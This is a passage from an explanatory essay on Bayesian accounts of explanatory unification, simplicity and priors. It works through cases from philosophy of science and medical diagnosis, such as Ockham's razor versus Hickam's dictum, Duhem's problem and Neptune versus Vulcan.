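These examples led Myrvold to separate two senses of unification. A hypothesis provides mutual-information unification when it makes facts more informative about each other, and common-origin unification when it traces them to one source. The two kinds often occur together. Blanchard (2018), in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, uses the example of two images of quasars (very bright, distant objects) that astronomers found in 1979 and that had the same spectrum. One explanation was that both images came from a single quasar, whose radiation a massive object had bent on its way to the earth. This explanation gives the images a common origin and lets astronomers predict the spectrum of one almost perfectly from the spectrum of the other.

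A hypothesis can connect facts in one of these senses but not the other, as in a medical case that Blanchard adapts from Lange. A patient has pleuritis, an inflammation around the lungs, and a rash across the cheeks. Lupus can cause both, or flu can cause the pleuritis and Bloom's syndrome the rash. Lupus gives the symptoms a common origin, but neither hypothesis has any co-explanation. Once we assume that the patient has lupus, for example, we learn nothing more about the pleuritis from the rash.

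Most people would still prefer lupus, and by Bayes' rule it is usually more probable. Suppose that each of the three diseases has a prior of 1 in 1,024 and causes each of its symptoms half the time, independently. Lupus scores −10 − 2 = −12 bits, and the pair of diseases scores −20 − 2 = −22. The 10-bit difference comes entirely from the priors. If lupus had a prior of about 1 in 4 million (−22 bits), it would score −24, and the pair would be four times as probable. Myrvold concludes that the shared origin adds no support of its own, and that the doctor only needs to know how common the diseases are.

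Blanchard tries to find a place for common origins within Bayes' rule. The idea is to split the prior according to the explanation that the hypothesis gives for each fact:

log-prior of H = log-prior of the explanation of E₁ + log-prior of the explanation of E₂ + explanatory coherence

Explanatory coherence is the informational relevance of the two explanations to each other. For flu and Bloom's syndrome it is 0, so the total is −10 − 10 + 0 = −20. For lupus, the same illness explains both symptoms, so the calculation counts it twice and then adds 10 to correct for that, giving −10 − 10 + 10 = −10. Blanchard takes this to show that a preference for unifying explanations comes from Bayes' rule and doesn't need a separate principle.

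The equation is correct, but explanatory coherence does not measure how well a hypothesis explains. Blanchard shows this with Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas. The law can help explain the pressures of two separate gases, and it contributes explanatory coherence because it appears in both explanations. The claim that gases behave as the law describes only by chance also contributes coherence. If the law had a prior of 1/8 and the chance version had a prior of one in a million, their coherence would be three bits and about 20 bits, respectively. The chance version scores higher because coherence corrects for counting a hypothesis's improbability twice, and this correction is larger for less probable hypotheses.

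Blanchard accepts this as a drawback of combining the two approaches and points out that coincidence hypotheses usually end up less probable than their rivals anyway, because their priors are so low. That is true, but Myrvold holds the same view. Blanchard explains why one common cause often has a higher prior than two separate causes, but doesn't show that a common origin deserves any credit beyond that higher prior.

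Myrvold doubts that a general rule could give common-origin hypotheses higher priors, because people can have other grounds for thinking such a hypothesis improbable, as Ptolemy did. The only rule he will defend is to give little prior credence to whatever one thinks improbable, which he admits is empty. A stronger rule would have to be justified by some difference between people and ideal Bayesian reasoners. Lipton had suggested that people differ in being bad at judging likelihoods, and that they may get closer to the right answer by asking what would explain the facts well. Myrvold allows this as a shortcut, as long as people correct it when it disagrees with a proper calculation.

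Common causes regain their link with mutual information when the evidence covers many cases. Suppose that a fraction p of people have some condition C, which raises the probability of symptom A from a₀ to a₁ and the probability of symptom B from b₀ to b₁. If the symptoms are independent among people with C and also among people without it, then in the whole population

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀)

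The symptoms of condition C occur together more often than they would by chance. Medical records that show this correlation therefore support a hypothesis that posits C, even though one symptom no longer makes another more likely once a patient is known to have C.

### Unification, prediction and the division of evidence

In *Discussion*, Malcolm Forster agrees that Myrvold has identified an important feature of unified theories, but argues that predictive accuracy explains its value better than Bayesian support does. He builds on his earlier argument with Sober that unified hypotheses are less able to fit noise.

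Myrvold had already given a reason to distinguish the advantage of unification from the avoidance of overfitting. In the Mars example, that advantage grows as measurements become more precise. If better instruments let astronomers distinguish 256 periods and intervals instead of 128, the connection is worth eight bits instead of seven. On Forster and Sober's account the advantage should shrink, because overfitting matters less when measurements are more precise. AIC's penalty for the bare Ptolemaic system's extra adjustable number stays the same however precise the instruments are.

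The two approaches suit different questions. An astronomer who only wants to know where Mars will be next year can fit both Ptolemaic speeds to good observations and predict almost as well as Copernicus, so a small penalty is reasonable. Someone who wants to know whether Mars circles the sun should give the match between the two numbers much more weight.

The philosopher Kit Patrick has raised a problem for several theories of unification. If unification bears on whether a hypothesis is true, a hypothesis should unify logically equivalent bodies of evidence equally well. Myrvold's measure doesn't meet this requirement because, like co-explanation, it depends on the choice of variables. Suppose an astronomer records Mars's period and the interval between its backward motions. Replacing that interval with the difference between it and the one a sun-centred system would predict leaves the information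 in the two records unchanged.

| | Descriptiveness | Co-explanation | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planets circle the sun | −7 | 0 | −7 |
| Ptolemy, bare | −14 | 0 | −14 |

Under the sun-centred hypothesis, a difference of zero is certain, so the hypothesis no longer has any co-explanation. Its lead of seven bits now comes entirely from descriptiveness.

Myrvold acknowledges that the measure applies to a set of separate statements, and that combining them into one changes the result. Patrick's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that unification, as Myrvold measures it, is a fixed relation between a hypothesis and the world. The objection does not affect the total support for the hypothesis.

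### The surprise of finding a unified theory

All these calculations use evidence that a theory is meant to predict. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, argue that the discovery of a unified theory can be evidence too. Scientists often face two sets of data so different that they doubt whether any single theory could cover both. If they then find one, they have learned that the data are of a kind that allows it. The best explanation may be that the correct theory is itself unified. (By "correct" Castellani and colleagues mean that the theory agrees with all the data anyone could collect in the area.)

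Let q be the prior probability that the correct theory is unified, and let s be the probability that some unified theory would fit the present data even if the correct one were not unified. After scientists find a unified theory that fits, the probability that the correct theory is unified becomes

q / [q + (1 − q) × s]

In their example, q is 2/11, or about 18%. If a unified theory was sure to exist anyway, s is 1 and the probability stays at 18%. If s is only 1/10, the probability rises to 69%. The unified theory that scientists have found might not be the correct one, and allowing for a possible second unified theory reduces the probability that it is correct to 66%.

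Castellani and colleagues apply this reasoning to grand unification in particle physics, which treats three of the fundamental forces as aspects of one. Only about 3% of the possible collections of particles would fit such a scheme, yet the known particles do. If grand unification had a prior probability of 3%, this fit would raise it to 49%.

This is the same source of support, described differently. The formula is Bayes' rule with likelihoods of 1 and s, and in the Mars example s is the one-in-128 chance that the interval would match by luck. The table already includes that chance, so adding credit for surprise would count it twice. Castellani and colleagues concede part of this. They say that one can describe the particle case through the constraints the scheme places on the data, without mentioning unification, and that their reasoner "discovers" mathematical facts that an ideal reasoner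 would have known from the start.

The argument is more useful where nobody can calculate the likelihoods. Mechanics and electromagnetism seemed to rest on incompatible principles until Einstein's special relativity covered both. Castellani and colleagues think that even if no experiment had yet favoured the new theory over the two older ones, physicists would have had good reason to take it seriously, because they had not expected that any such theory could exist.

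The value of s also helps identify connections that deserve little credit. For decades, researchers tried to link the spread of the Indo-European languages to another great expansion, either of farming from Anatolia, beginning around the sixth millennium BC, or of horse riding from the Eurasian steppe around 3000 BC. The evidence placed few limits on such accounts, so a careful researcher could expect to find one that fitted whether or not it was true. With s this close to 1, finding one gives very little support. According to Castellani and colleagues, genetic studies have since discredited both accounts and point to a more complicated history. They make the same criticism of conspiracy theories, which can connect almost anything.

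### When people see too much connection

People who look for connections can also miss the cases that don't fit. Psychologists already knew that students who explain material to themselves often learn it better. Williams and Lombrozo, in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, proposed that this happens because explaining leads people to interpret what they are learning as an instance of a unifying pattern. If so, explaining should help learning when a pattern holds throughout and may harm it when the pattern has exceptions.

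Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested the second half of this prediction in two experiments, reported in *The Hazards of Explanation*. Participants learned to sort examples into artefact categories in one experiment and social categories in the other. Some tried to explain why examples belonged to their categories, while others studied without explaining. When the pattern had exceptions, explaining made learning worse, because participants extended the pattern to cases that it did not fit. In a related experiment, described in *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns*, the same researchers tested whether explaining has this effect when people learn to predict how individuals behave.

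A calculation with invented numbers shows why exceptions count so heavily against a hypothesis. Suppose a learner sees ten objects and notices a feature that indicates the right category for eight of them. The table gives the log-likelihood of the ten correct labels for different degrees of trust in the feature.

| Probability that the feature indicates the right category | Log-likelihood in bits |
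|---|---|
| 50% (the feature is useless) | −10.0 |
| 80% | −7.2 |
| 99% | −13.4 |

A learner who trusts the feature with 80% confidence does better than one who ignores it. A learner who trusts it with 99% confidence does worse than either, because each exception carries a penalty of 6.6 bits, while each success gains less than one bit over guessing. This learner has noticed a real pattern but wrongly treats it as nearly universal.

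Wojtowicz and DeDeo attribute overgeneralisation to giving co-explanation too much weight. The experiments fit that account but don't establish it, because explaining may instead change which hypotheses people think of. Someone looking for one rule that covers all ten objects may never consider a rule with two exceptions.

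## How background knowledge changes the price of complexity

Lupus ranked above flu and Bloom's syndrome only because all three diseases were equally rare in the example. The contextual prior includes how common a disease is, and such domain knowledge can make a more complicated hypothesis more probable than a simpler one.

In the example of the missing colleague, adding food poisoning to flu lowered the prior by six bits, because only one person in 64 has food poisoning in a given week. Suppose she went to a wedding on Sunday where the fish made half the guests ill. Flu without food poisoning and flu with it then have the same prior, 1/128. The second illness makes a full week's absence twice as likely, so flu with food poisoning is twice as probable as flu alone.

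Contextual priors also draw on knowledge of mechanisms. Flu spreads within households, so if the colleague's husband has it, her own chance of having it is well above 1 in 64. Wojtowicz and DeDeo add that people immediately find some causal connections implausible, and prefer explanations in which diseases cause symptoms to ones in which symptoms cause diseases.

The reliability of sources matters too. Suppose that 1 patient in 100 has diabetes, and that a clinic's records list it for 90% of those who have it. If the records also list it by mistake for 1% of the other patients, a patient whose record lists diabetes has a 48% chance of having it. If they list it by mistake for 10%, the chance is only 8%. A doctor who reads the record before seeing the patient starts from 48% or 8%, depending on the clinic's error rate, and must not count the record again as new evidence.

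### One disease or several

Doctors have two conflicting maxims about complexity. Ockham's razor is the advice to look for a single diagnosis that explains all of a patient's symptoms. Hickam's dictum, attributed to the American physician John Hickam, is that "a patient can have as many diseases as he damn well pleases".

Suppose that one rare disease affects 1 person in 100,000 and would explain all the symptoms. Two common diseases, which affect 1 in 50 and 1 in 100, would explain them together. If the common diseases are independent, 1 person in 5,000 has both, so the two-disease hypothesis starts out 20 times as probable as the rare disease. (Excluding people who have the rare disease and a common one as well changes this only to 20.6.)

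The calculation assumes that the diseases are independent and that the published rates apply to this patient. The advantage also remains after accounting for the symptoms only if the two hypotheses make those symptoms about equally likely. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Two common diseases compared with the rare one |
|---|---|
| As above | 20 times as probable |
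| People with the first common disease are three times as likely as others on average to have the second | 60 times as probable |
| The rare disease always causes all the symptoms, but each common disease causes its share only one time in five | 0.8 times as probable |
| Every disease lasts ten years, and all the symptoms began in the same week | 1/26 as probable |

The last row differs so much because the published rates count everyone who has a disease, including people who have had it for years. Many people have two common diseases, but very few develop both in the same week. If the doctor already knows that the patient has the first disease, only the second has to begin that week, which is 1,000 times as probable as the rare disease beginning that week.

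Some textbook writers have tried to derive Ockham's razor from probability theory, arguing that two diseases together are always less probable than one of them. Autzen (2022), in *Diagnostic Parsimony*, objects that, by this reasoning, doctors should always prefer a diagnosis of bacterial pneumonia to one of pneumonia with an airway tumour, even for a 70-year-old with a long history of smoking who has started to cough up blood. The argument justifies only the razor of silence, as with flu and food poisoning, but doctors who diagnose pneumonia usually mean pneumonia and nothing else.

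When the simple diagnosis is pneumonia without a tumour, its probability depends on the patient. Suppose that coughing up blood is ten times as likely with a tumour as with pneumonia alone. If a healthy teenager with pneumonia has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a tumour, coughing up blood raises it to about 1 in 10,000. If the elderly smoker's chance is 1 in 20, it rises to 34%. Pneumonia alone is still the likelier diagnosis for the smoker, but any sensible doctor would investigate further. As Autzen points out, the decision to test or treat depends on the benefits and harms as well as on which diagnosis is more probable. Autzen therefore accepts the razor as a rule of thumb for young, otherwise healthy patients, but considers it unsafe for elderly patients with several chronic illnesses.

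Single case reports cannot show which maxim is right more often. Autzen discusses a report that presents a patient with two rare tumours as evidence against Ockham's razor. The report does not compare the two tumours with any single disease that would explain the same symptoms, so the case shows only that improbable things happen.

In *Hickam's Dictum*, Aberegg, Poole and Locke (2024) studied the question more systematically by collecting published cases that doctors had linked to the dictum or described as exceptions to the razor. According to an account in The Hospitalist, 40% of the multiple diagnoses involved causally linked diseases, and almost a third of the cases involved a condition the patient already had. Sometimes the second condition caused no symptoms and doctors found it by accident. Independent diseases that each caused symptoms were a "rare minority", according to a research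 alert from Newswise. The last row of the table would lead us to expect this pattern.

Aberegg and colleagues also examined 220 case records and problem-solving reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and every final diagnosis was unifying. If these were a random sample of patients, we could be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 1.4% of cases. But journals choose instructive cases and are more likely to publish a puzzle with one satisfying solution. A diagnosis also counts as unifying if it includes several diseases, each leading to the next. The result therefore favours looking for a causal connection more than it favours choosing the diagnosis with the fewest diseases.

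Genetic testing gives a different kind of estimate, because sequencing can examine many genes at once, so testing need not end at the first plausible diagnosis. Lemos Ferreira, Catanho and colleagues (2023), in the *Proceedings of the 27th Annual Meeting* of the Portuguese Society of Human Genetics, cite an estimate that 7% of cases have two separate genetic diagnoses. That share is not negligible, but it applies to patients of genetics clinics, not to patients in general.

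Doctors may also stop looking for other conditions too early. The Hospitalist reports that older patients with a known chronic illness were 30% to 60% less likely than similar patients without it to receive treatment for an unrelated second condition. Some of these doctors may have known about the second condition and decided that treating the first was more urgent, so the figure is only indirect evidence of misdiagnosis.

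### An untested drug and aspirin

Dubova and colleagues contrasted the assumption that an untested drug does nothing with the assumption that aspirin has no side effects. Suppose, for illustration, that before any trial a new drug has a 10% chance of producing the benefit under study, and aspirin has a 90% chance of producing a particular side effect. A small trial of each then gives results three times as probable if the effect is real as if it is not. These results raise the probability of the new drug's benefit to 25% and of aspirin's side effect to 96%. "No effect" is equally simple in both trials and fits both sets of results equally badly, yet it remains the best hypothesis for the new drug and is a very poor one for aspirin.

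Dubova and colleagues find the same dependence on subject matter elsewhere. They see little evidence that complex models predict reoffending better than models based on a few important variables. In psychology, however, models often predict poorly because they leave out details of the population, time and place that affect the outcome. The biologist Francis Crick saw a similar difference between whole sciences, warning that Ockham's razor is useful in physics but can be "a very dangerous implement in biology" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

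### Norton's material theory of induction

John Norton thinks examples like these show that all inductive reasoning, meaning reasoning that goes beyond what the evidence strictly implies, depends on facts about its subject matter. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) compares two inferences. The first is that since some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, all samples do. The second is that since some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, all samples do. The two have the same form, but chemists accept the first and would reject the second, because samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

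Norton argues that restricting the general rule to uniform kinds of thing does not repair it, because "uniform" either means "suitable for generalising about", which makes the rule circular, or has to be spelled out with facts about elements and waxes, which makes the rule no longer general. Norton concludes that "all induction is local", meaning that facts about a domain license the inferences people make in it.

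Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* uses an example to show how appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts. Someone walking on a beach sees a line of alternating left and right footprints and infers that one bird made them, which is a simpler explanation than two one-legged birds hopping in step. Further on, many tracks criss-cross the sand. Almost everyone would infer a flock, even though a single bird could have made them all and would again be the simpler explanation. Knowledge of birds explains both judgements, since one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common.

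Defenders of general virtues have several answers. Norton accepts the most modest one, that it is useful to investigate simple hypotheses first. When Edwin Hubble proposed in 1929 that galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance, a straight line was easy to work with, and new data would have exposed a mistake quickly. A tenth-degree polynomial could have fit many more observations before failing. These are reasons to try the straight line first, even if linear laws are no more likely to be true than others, but not reasons to believe it.

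Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, argues that Norton's local inferences need general principles. For example, the claim that samples of an element share their physical properties goes far beyond the samples chemists have tested. If that claim has to be supported by another local fact, that fact will need support too. Worrall thinks Norton recognises this problem but does not answer it adequately. Worrall would instead rely on a sophisticated form of the hypothetico-deductive method.

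The philosopher Gerhard Schurz looks for a universal rule for choosing among prediction methods. Schurz's proposal, meta-induction, compares the track records of the available methods and relies on those that have done best. Schurz offers a proof that this strategy is optimal. *The material theory of object-induction and the universal optimality of meta-induction* presents it as a complement to Norton's theory, with local rules for predicting events and meta-induction for choosing among them. The proof alone does not show that any particular method is good. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, separates the proof from a second step, which is meant to show that meta-induction selects ordinary induction in our world. That second step depends on facts about how the methods have performed.

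A Bayesian can concede more to Norton and still keep a general rule. The rates of 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 come from medicine, and whether the diseases are independent is also a medical question. But once a doctor has those facts, multiplying the rates and comparing likelihoods works the same way as it would for birds or galaxies. Norton regards Bayes' rule as one more universal template, which cannot justify an inference until someone puts facts into it. That is a strong objection to penalizing every extra cause by the same number of bits in every subject. It is much weaker against the rule for adding up the bits, because the material theory has no replacement for that rule when several local facts support different hypotheses.

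### Matching the explanation to the event

People may also judge how complex an explanation should be by looking at the event they want to explain. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, tested whether people prefer explanations that match the event's complexity. Participants read about events such as a university having a great year. Some read one detail, such as the university's first appearance in a national top twenty, while others read three.

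In the first study, 286 people rated how complex a satisfying explanation would be on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 4.95 for events with one detail and 5.59 for events with three. In the second, 201 people wrote their own explanations, using about 31 words for complex events and 26 for simple ones. Independent raters judged the explanations of complex events to be more complex. But people gave almost the same number of causes for both, 1.29 for complex events and 1.26 for simple ones, and elaborated more on the causes they gave for complex events.

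In the third study, 523 people rated how satisfied they were with explanations from the second. More complex explanations were more satisfying for both kinds of event, but each extra point of complexity added 0.52 points of satisfaction for complex events and only 0.24 for simple ones. The fourth study, with 253 people, kept the number of details at two and varied whether they were both good, both bad or mixed. Mixed news called for slightly more complex explanations (an average rating of 5.67 against 5.15), so the length of the description cannot account for the whole effect.

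Complexity matching would be a sensible contextual prior in a domain where complicated events usually have complicated causes. It often makes sense for mixed news, because something that improves a whole university does not explain why part of it got worse. It makes less sense for three successes. Suppose that each success has a one-in-eight chance of happening by separate good luck, and that an excellent new president, with a prior of 1/64, would guarantee all three. In log probability, luck scores −3 bits and the president −6 for one success, but luck scores −9 and the president still −6 for three, so the single cause does better as there is more to explain. The experiments measured satisfaction and perceived complexity, not judgments of which explanation was more probable, so they do not show that people get such cases wrong.

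### Priors that are too strong or too weak

Enough evidence should still overcome a low prior. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, or about −20 bits, and each of several independent test results is eight times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Seven such results make the hypothesis more probable than not. Someone who starts at −100 bits needs 34 such results, and someone who starts with a probability of zero will never change their mind.

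*Occam's Razor Versus Hickam's Dictum* describes a patient with epidermolysis bullosa, a rare disease that makes the skin blister, who also had urinary symptoms. The doctors first attributed these to the skin disease, but the patient had a separate urinary infection. Such infections are common, so the added complexity of a second diagnosis should have counted little against it. Researchers make a similar mistake when they fit a model that excludes the truth, which amounts to giving the truth a prior probability of zero. For example, Dubova and colleagues mention that simple models of brain activity can show rhythmic signals when the activity is only changing slowly across space and time.

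If priors are too weak, the hypothesis that fits best will be judged the most probable, however far-fetched it is. Giving all four original explanations of the colleague's absence the same prior would make dismissal 57% probable, flu with food poisoning 29% and flu alone 14%. Given the same prior, abduction by a kidnapper who always holds people from Monday to Friday would be as probable as dismissal, because it also makes all five absences certain.

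Extra detail can make a story seem more probable. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, a survey study, found that 78.1% of physicians rated the success of a two-step sequence as more probable than the success of at least one of its steps, although a sequence can't be more likely to succeed than any of its steps. A doctor who made the same mistake in diagnosis would think that adding a second disease left the diagnosis just as probable, or even made it more probable.

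Most people can't state their priors exactly, but they can work out how far a prior would have to move to change the answer. In the original table, flu leads dismissal by two bits, so dismissal would win at a firm that dismisses people more than four times as often. Flu leads heavy traffic by 13 bits. Traffic already has a prior of one half, so even certainty that the roads were bad would narrow that gap by only one bit.

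## How revising a hypothesis can make it unfalsifiable

When the missing colleague's name disappeared from the staff directory, the score for the flu hypothesis fell by ten bits, from −8 to −18. Someone who wanted to keep the hypothesis could add that a clerk deleted her name by mistake, which would make its absence certain. But if clerical mistakes explain every name that goes missing without a dismissal, the prior probability of a clerk deleting hers was 1 in 1,024. The revision adds ten bits for likelihood and subtracts ten for the prior, so flu with a clerical error also scores −18.

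Patching a hypothesis like this does no harm if one considers both changes. Someone who considers only the better fit can explain away every failure. The hypothesis then becomes unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation would count against it. Other hypotheses are unfalsifiable from the start because they are too vague to rule out any observation.

### Vague hypotheses and patched ones

Suppose a tipster claims to have a method for picking tennis winners, then gets four of ten picks wrong. The tipster could save the claim by making it vaguer, saying that form matters but anything can happen on the day. If this means that all 1,024 possible sets of winners were equally probable, no set could have refuted the vaguer claim, and its log-likelihood is −10 bits whoever wins.

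The tipster could instead say that the method always works unless some disturbance reverses the result, and then find a sore wrist or a gust of wind in each of the four matches. This revised claim fits all ten results. But the tipster could have excused any other set of matches just as easily, so the claim that disturbances struck exactly these four has a low prior probability.

| Claim | Change in prior | Log-likelihood | Total in bits |
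|---|---|---|---|
| Anything can happen | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Patched, if half of all matches have a disturbance | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Patched, if a tenth of all matches have one | −14.2 | 0 | −14.2 |

The first two totals agree because the vague claim is the average of all the patched claims the tipster might have made. The penalty is the same whether it appears in the likelihood or in the prior. If disturbances are rare, four in ten matches is harder to believe, and the patched claim does worse than a coin toss.

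A vague claim can still lose to a bolder one, even though nothing can refute it. If a second tipster gave each pick an 80% chance and got eight of the same ten matches right, the log-likelihood of that tipster's claim would be −7.2 bits. Given equal priors, the claim would then be about seven times as probable as "anything can happen". So the open-mindedness that Wojtowicz and DeDeo mention in favour of low-power hypotheses is worth less once there is a more definite hypothesis that roughly fits the facts.

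### Dividing the blame

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis on its own. To predict where a planet will appear, an astronomer needs a law of gravity and assumptions about how telescopes work and which other bodies are pulling on the planet. Philosophers call these assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. If the planet appears elsewhere, at least one of the hypotheses must be false, but, as Duhem wrote, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in Gershman, 2018, *How to never be wrong*). The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all beliefs about the world.

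Probability theory can show how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in each hypothesis behind it, which logic alone cannot do. Suppose a physicist assigns a prior probability of 0.9 to a central hypothesis and 0.6 to the auxiliary hypothesis that an instrument is working properly, and treats the two as independent. The observed data are impossible if both hypotheses are true and have a probability of 0.5 otherwise.

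| Central hypothesis | Auxiliary | Prior | Probability of the data | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| true | false | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 78% |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 13% |
| false | false | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 9% |

The probability of the central hypothesis falls from 0.9 to 0.78, and that of the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to 0.13. The physicist can reasonably conclude that the instrument is faulty and keep the central hypothesis, but with less confidence, because the probability that the central hypothesis is false has more than doubled.

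The philosopher Michael Strevens derived a general formula for cases like this, in which the data do nothing except rule out the combination of the two hypotheses. With h for the central hypothesis, a for the auxiliary and d for the data,

P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46, or 0.78 again. The more confident the physicist was in the auxiliary, the more probability the central hypothesis loses.

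Gershman stresses that the formula assumes that whatever replaces a false auxiliary makes the data about as probable as the rival hypotheses do. Suppose a faulty instrument would produce these particular data only one time in 20 if the central hypothesis is true, and the other probabilities stay the same. The probability of the central hypothesis then drops to 0.26. So saying that the instrument must have been faulty isn't enough unless the fault would explain the result that actually occurred.

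### Why the rivals matter

The philosopher Jon Dorling applied this analysis to the moon, which seemed to be slowly speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory implied this acceleration, and astronomers took the result as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, which meant that the observation conflicted with the theory. Astronomers treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment and gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction and similar effects were too small to matter.

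Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, gives Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6, the same as in the physicist's case. But the theory falls only to 0.897, while the auxiliary falls to 0.003. The results differ because every rival in the physicist's case explained the data even if the instrument was sound. Dorling estimates that theories able to explain the moon's motion without tidal friction or anything similar had only about 2% of the probability astronomers gave to Newton's rivals.

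The table shows how much this matters. The last two rows swap the priors.

| Central hypothesis before | Auxiliary before | Share of rivals that explain the data without blaming the auxiliary | Central hypothesis after | Auxiliary after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | all | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 2% | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | all | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 2% | 0.56 | 0.07 |

If all the rivals explain the data, the less probable hypothesis loses more. In the last row, the auxiliary starts out much more probable than the central hypothesis but still gets nearly all the blame. This is because giving up the auxiliary explains the data, whereas giving up the central hypothesis would hardly help.

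Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. They rose, as most rival theories suggested they would. Marx also couldn't treat the auxiliary assumptions as doubtful without making the predicted revolution doubtful too. Suppose a central hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.9 and its auxiliary with 0.99, and every rival makes the result certain. The probability of the central hypothesis then falls to 0.08, even if a false auxiliary would explain the result perfectly.

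Knowing how an instrument might fail also helps. During the 1919 solar eclipse, two telescopes at Sobral in Brazil measured how far the sun bends starlight. The smaller telescope's result fitted Einstein's prediction, while the larger one's fitted Newton's. The experimenters rejected the larger telescope's result, although they had no direct evidence of a fault. Heat could have distorted its mirror and moved the stars' images from Einstein's predicted positions towards Newton's, and it was hard to think of a fault in the smaller telescope that would do the reverse. Dorling thinks they were right to treat the two results unequally.

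A failed prediction can make a hypothesis more probable. Dorling's example is an experiment by Einstein and the physicist Wander de Haas to test whether tiny circulating electric currents cause magnetism. On Dorling's account, the predicted effect appeared, but its size was off by a factor of two. Nobody could explain the discrepancy, but there was little reason to expect any such effect without the currents, so physicists accepted the result as strong support for the hypothesis.

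Critics suspect that such calculations can justify any reaction, because the philosopher chooses the priors afterwards. Hartmann (2024) recalls that the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo mocked the moon case as "Dorling's Homework Problem", and doubts that the solution would have impressed Imre Lakatos, whose account of such rescues Dorling hoped to improve on. Dorling replies that the conclusion survives large changes in the numbers. With a prior of 0.99 for the auxiliary, Newton's theory would still have a probability of 0.75 after the conflict and the auxiliary only 0.165. This is a better defence of the priors than of the 2%, which is also a guess and affects the result more.

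### How many rescues are too many

Blaming an auxiliary once is reasonable if it was already doubtful, if giving it up would explain the result, and if most rivals do no better, but repeated blame counts increasingly against the central hypothesis. Suppose a central hypothesis with a prior of 0.9 fails a series of tests. Each test has its own independent auxiliary with a prior of 0.6, and someone blames the auxiliary every time. The table gives the probability of the central hypothesis in two cases. In the first, all its rivals explain every failure. In the second, only a small group with 2% of the rivals' combined probability does, and the remaining rivals, like the central hypothesis, can explain a failure only if the auxiliary is false.

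| Failures | All rivals explain them | Only 2% of rivals explain them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 78% | 90% |
| 3 | 37% | 87% |
| 5 | 8% | 75% |
| 7 | 1% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 4% |

In the middle column, each rescue multiplies the odds by 0.4, the probability that the auxiliary was false. Each rescue is as plausible as the one before, but after three of them the central hypothesis is more likely false than true. In the last column, the small group of rivals starts at a probability of only 0.2% but overtakes the central hypothesis at the seventh failure. A hypothesis can therefore survive many failures while nobody has a better one, then lose quickly to a rival that explains all of those failures.

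An excuse that covers several failures lowers the probability of the central hypothesis no more than an excuse for one. If the same faulty clock spoiled three experiments, that probability would fall to 78%, not 37%. Gershman finds a similar pattern in research on stereotypes. Weber and Crocker found in 1983 that people revised a stereotype more when the traits that contradicted it were spread across many members of the group than when they were concentrated in a few. People can set aside a few unusual members as a separate type, but they need many exceptions when the contradictions are spread widely.

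### Neptune, Vulcan and Mercury

A revision that rescues a theory seems much more credible if it passes a test of its own. For decades after the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers could not reconcile its orbit with Newton's theory. In 1845, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the gravity of an unseen planet would account for the discrepancy. The following year, the Berlin astronomer Johann Galle looked where Le Verrier had suggested and found Neptune.

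Mercury posed a similar problem. The point of its orbit nearest the sun advanced about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) per century more than the pull of the other planets could explain. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, this time closer to the sun than Mercury, called Vulcan. Several observers reported seeing it. Nobody could confirm the sightings, but Le Verrier died convinced that the planet existed.

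Astronomers proposed both Neptune and Vulcan to save the same theory, and Neptune's success made Vulcan more plausible. The difference was that searches found Neptune but not Vulcan. Suppose an unseen planet starts with a probability of one half, a search has a 90% chance of finding it if it exists, and a search has a 1% chance of finding some other new planet by luck. A successful search raises the probability to 99%, while one failed search lowers it to 9% and a second lowers it to 1%.

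Someone could object that a failed search is weak evidence against Vulcan because the sun's glare might hide the planet. If a search had only a one in five chance of finding Vulcan when it was there, finding nothing would lower the probability that it exists only from 50% to about 44%. This objection may be fair, but anyone who makes it also has to accept that the hypothesis will be hard to test.

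Astronomers also tried to explain Mercury's orbit by proposing a ring of matter around the sun, a slightly flattened sun, or an exponent in Newton's law of gravity slightly different from 2. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, treat these as "fudged" versions of Newton's theory because each had a quantity that astronomers could adjust to match the orbit. General relativity, which Einstein announced in 1915, had no such quantity. Its prediction followed from the known values of the gravitational constant and the speed of light.

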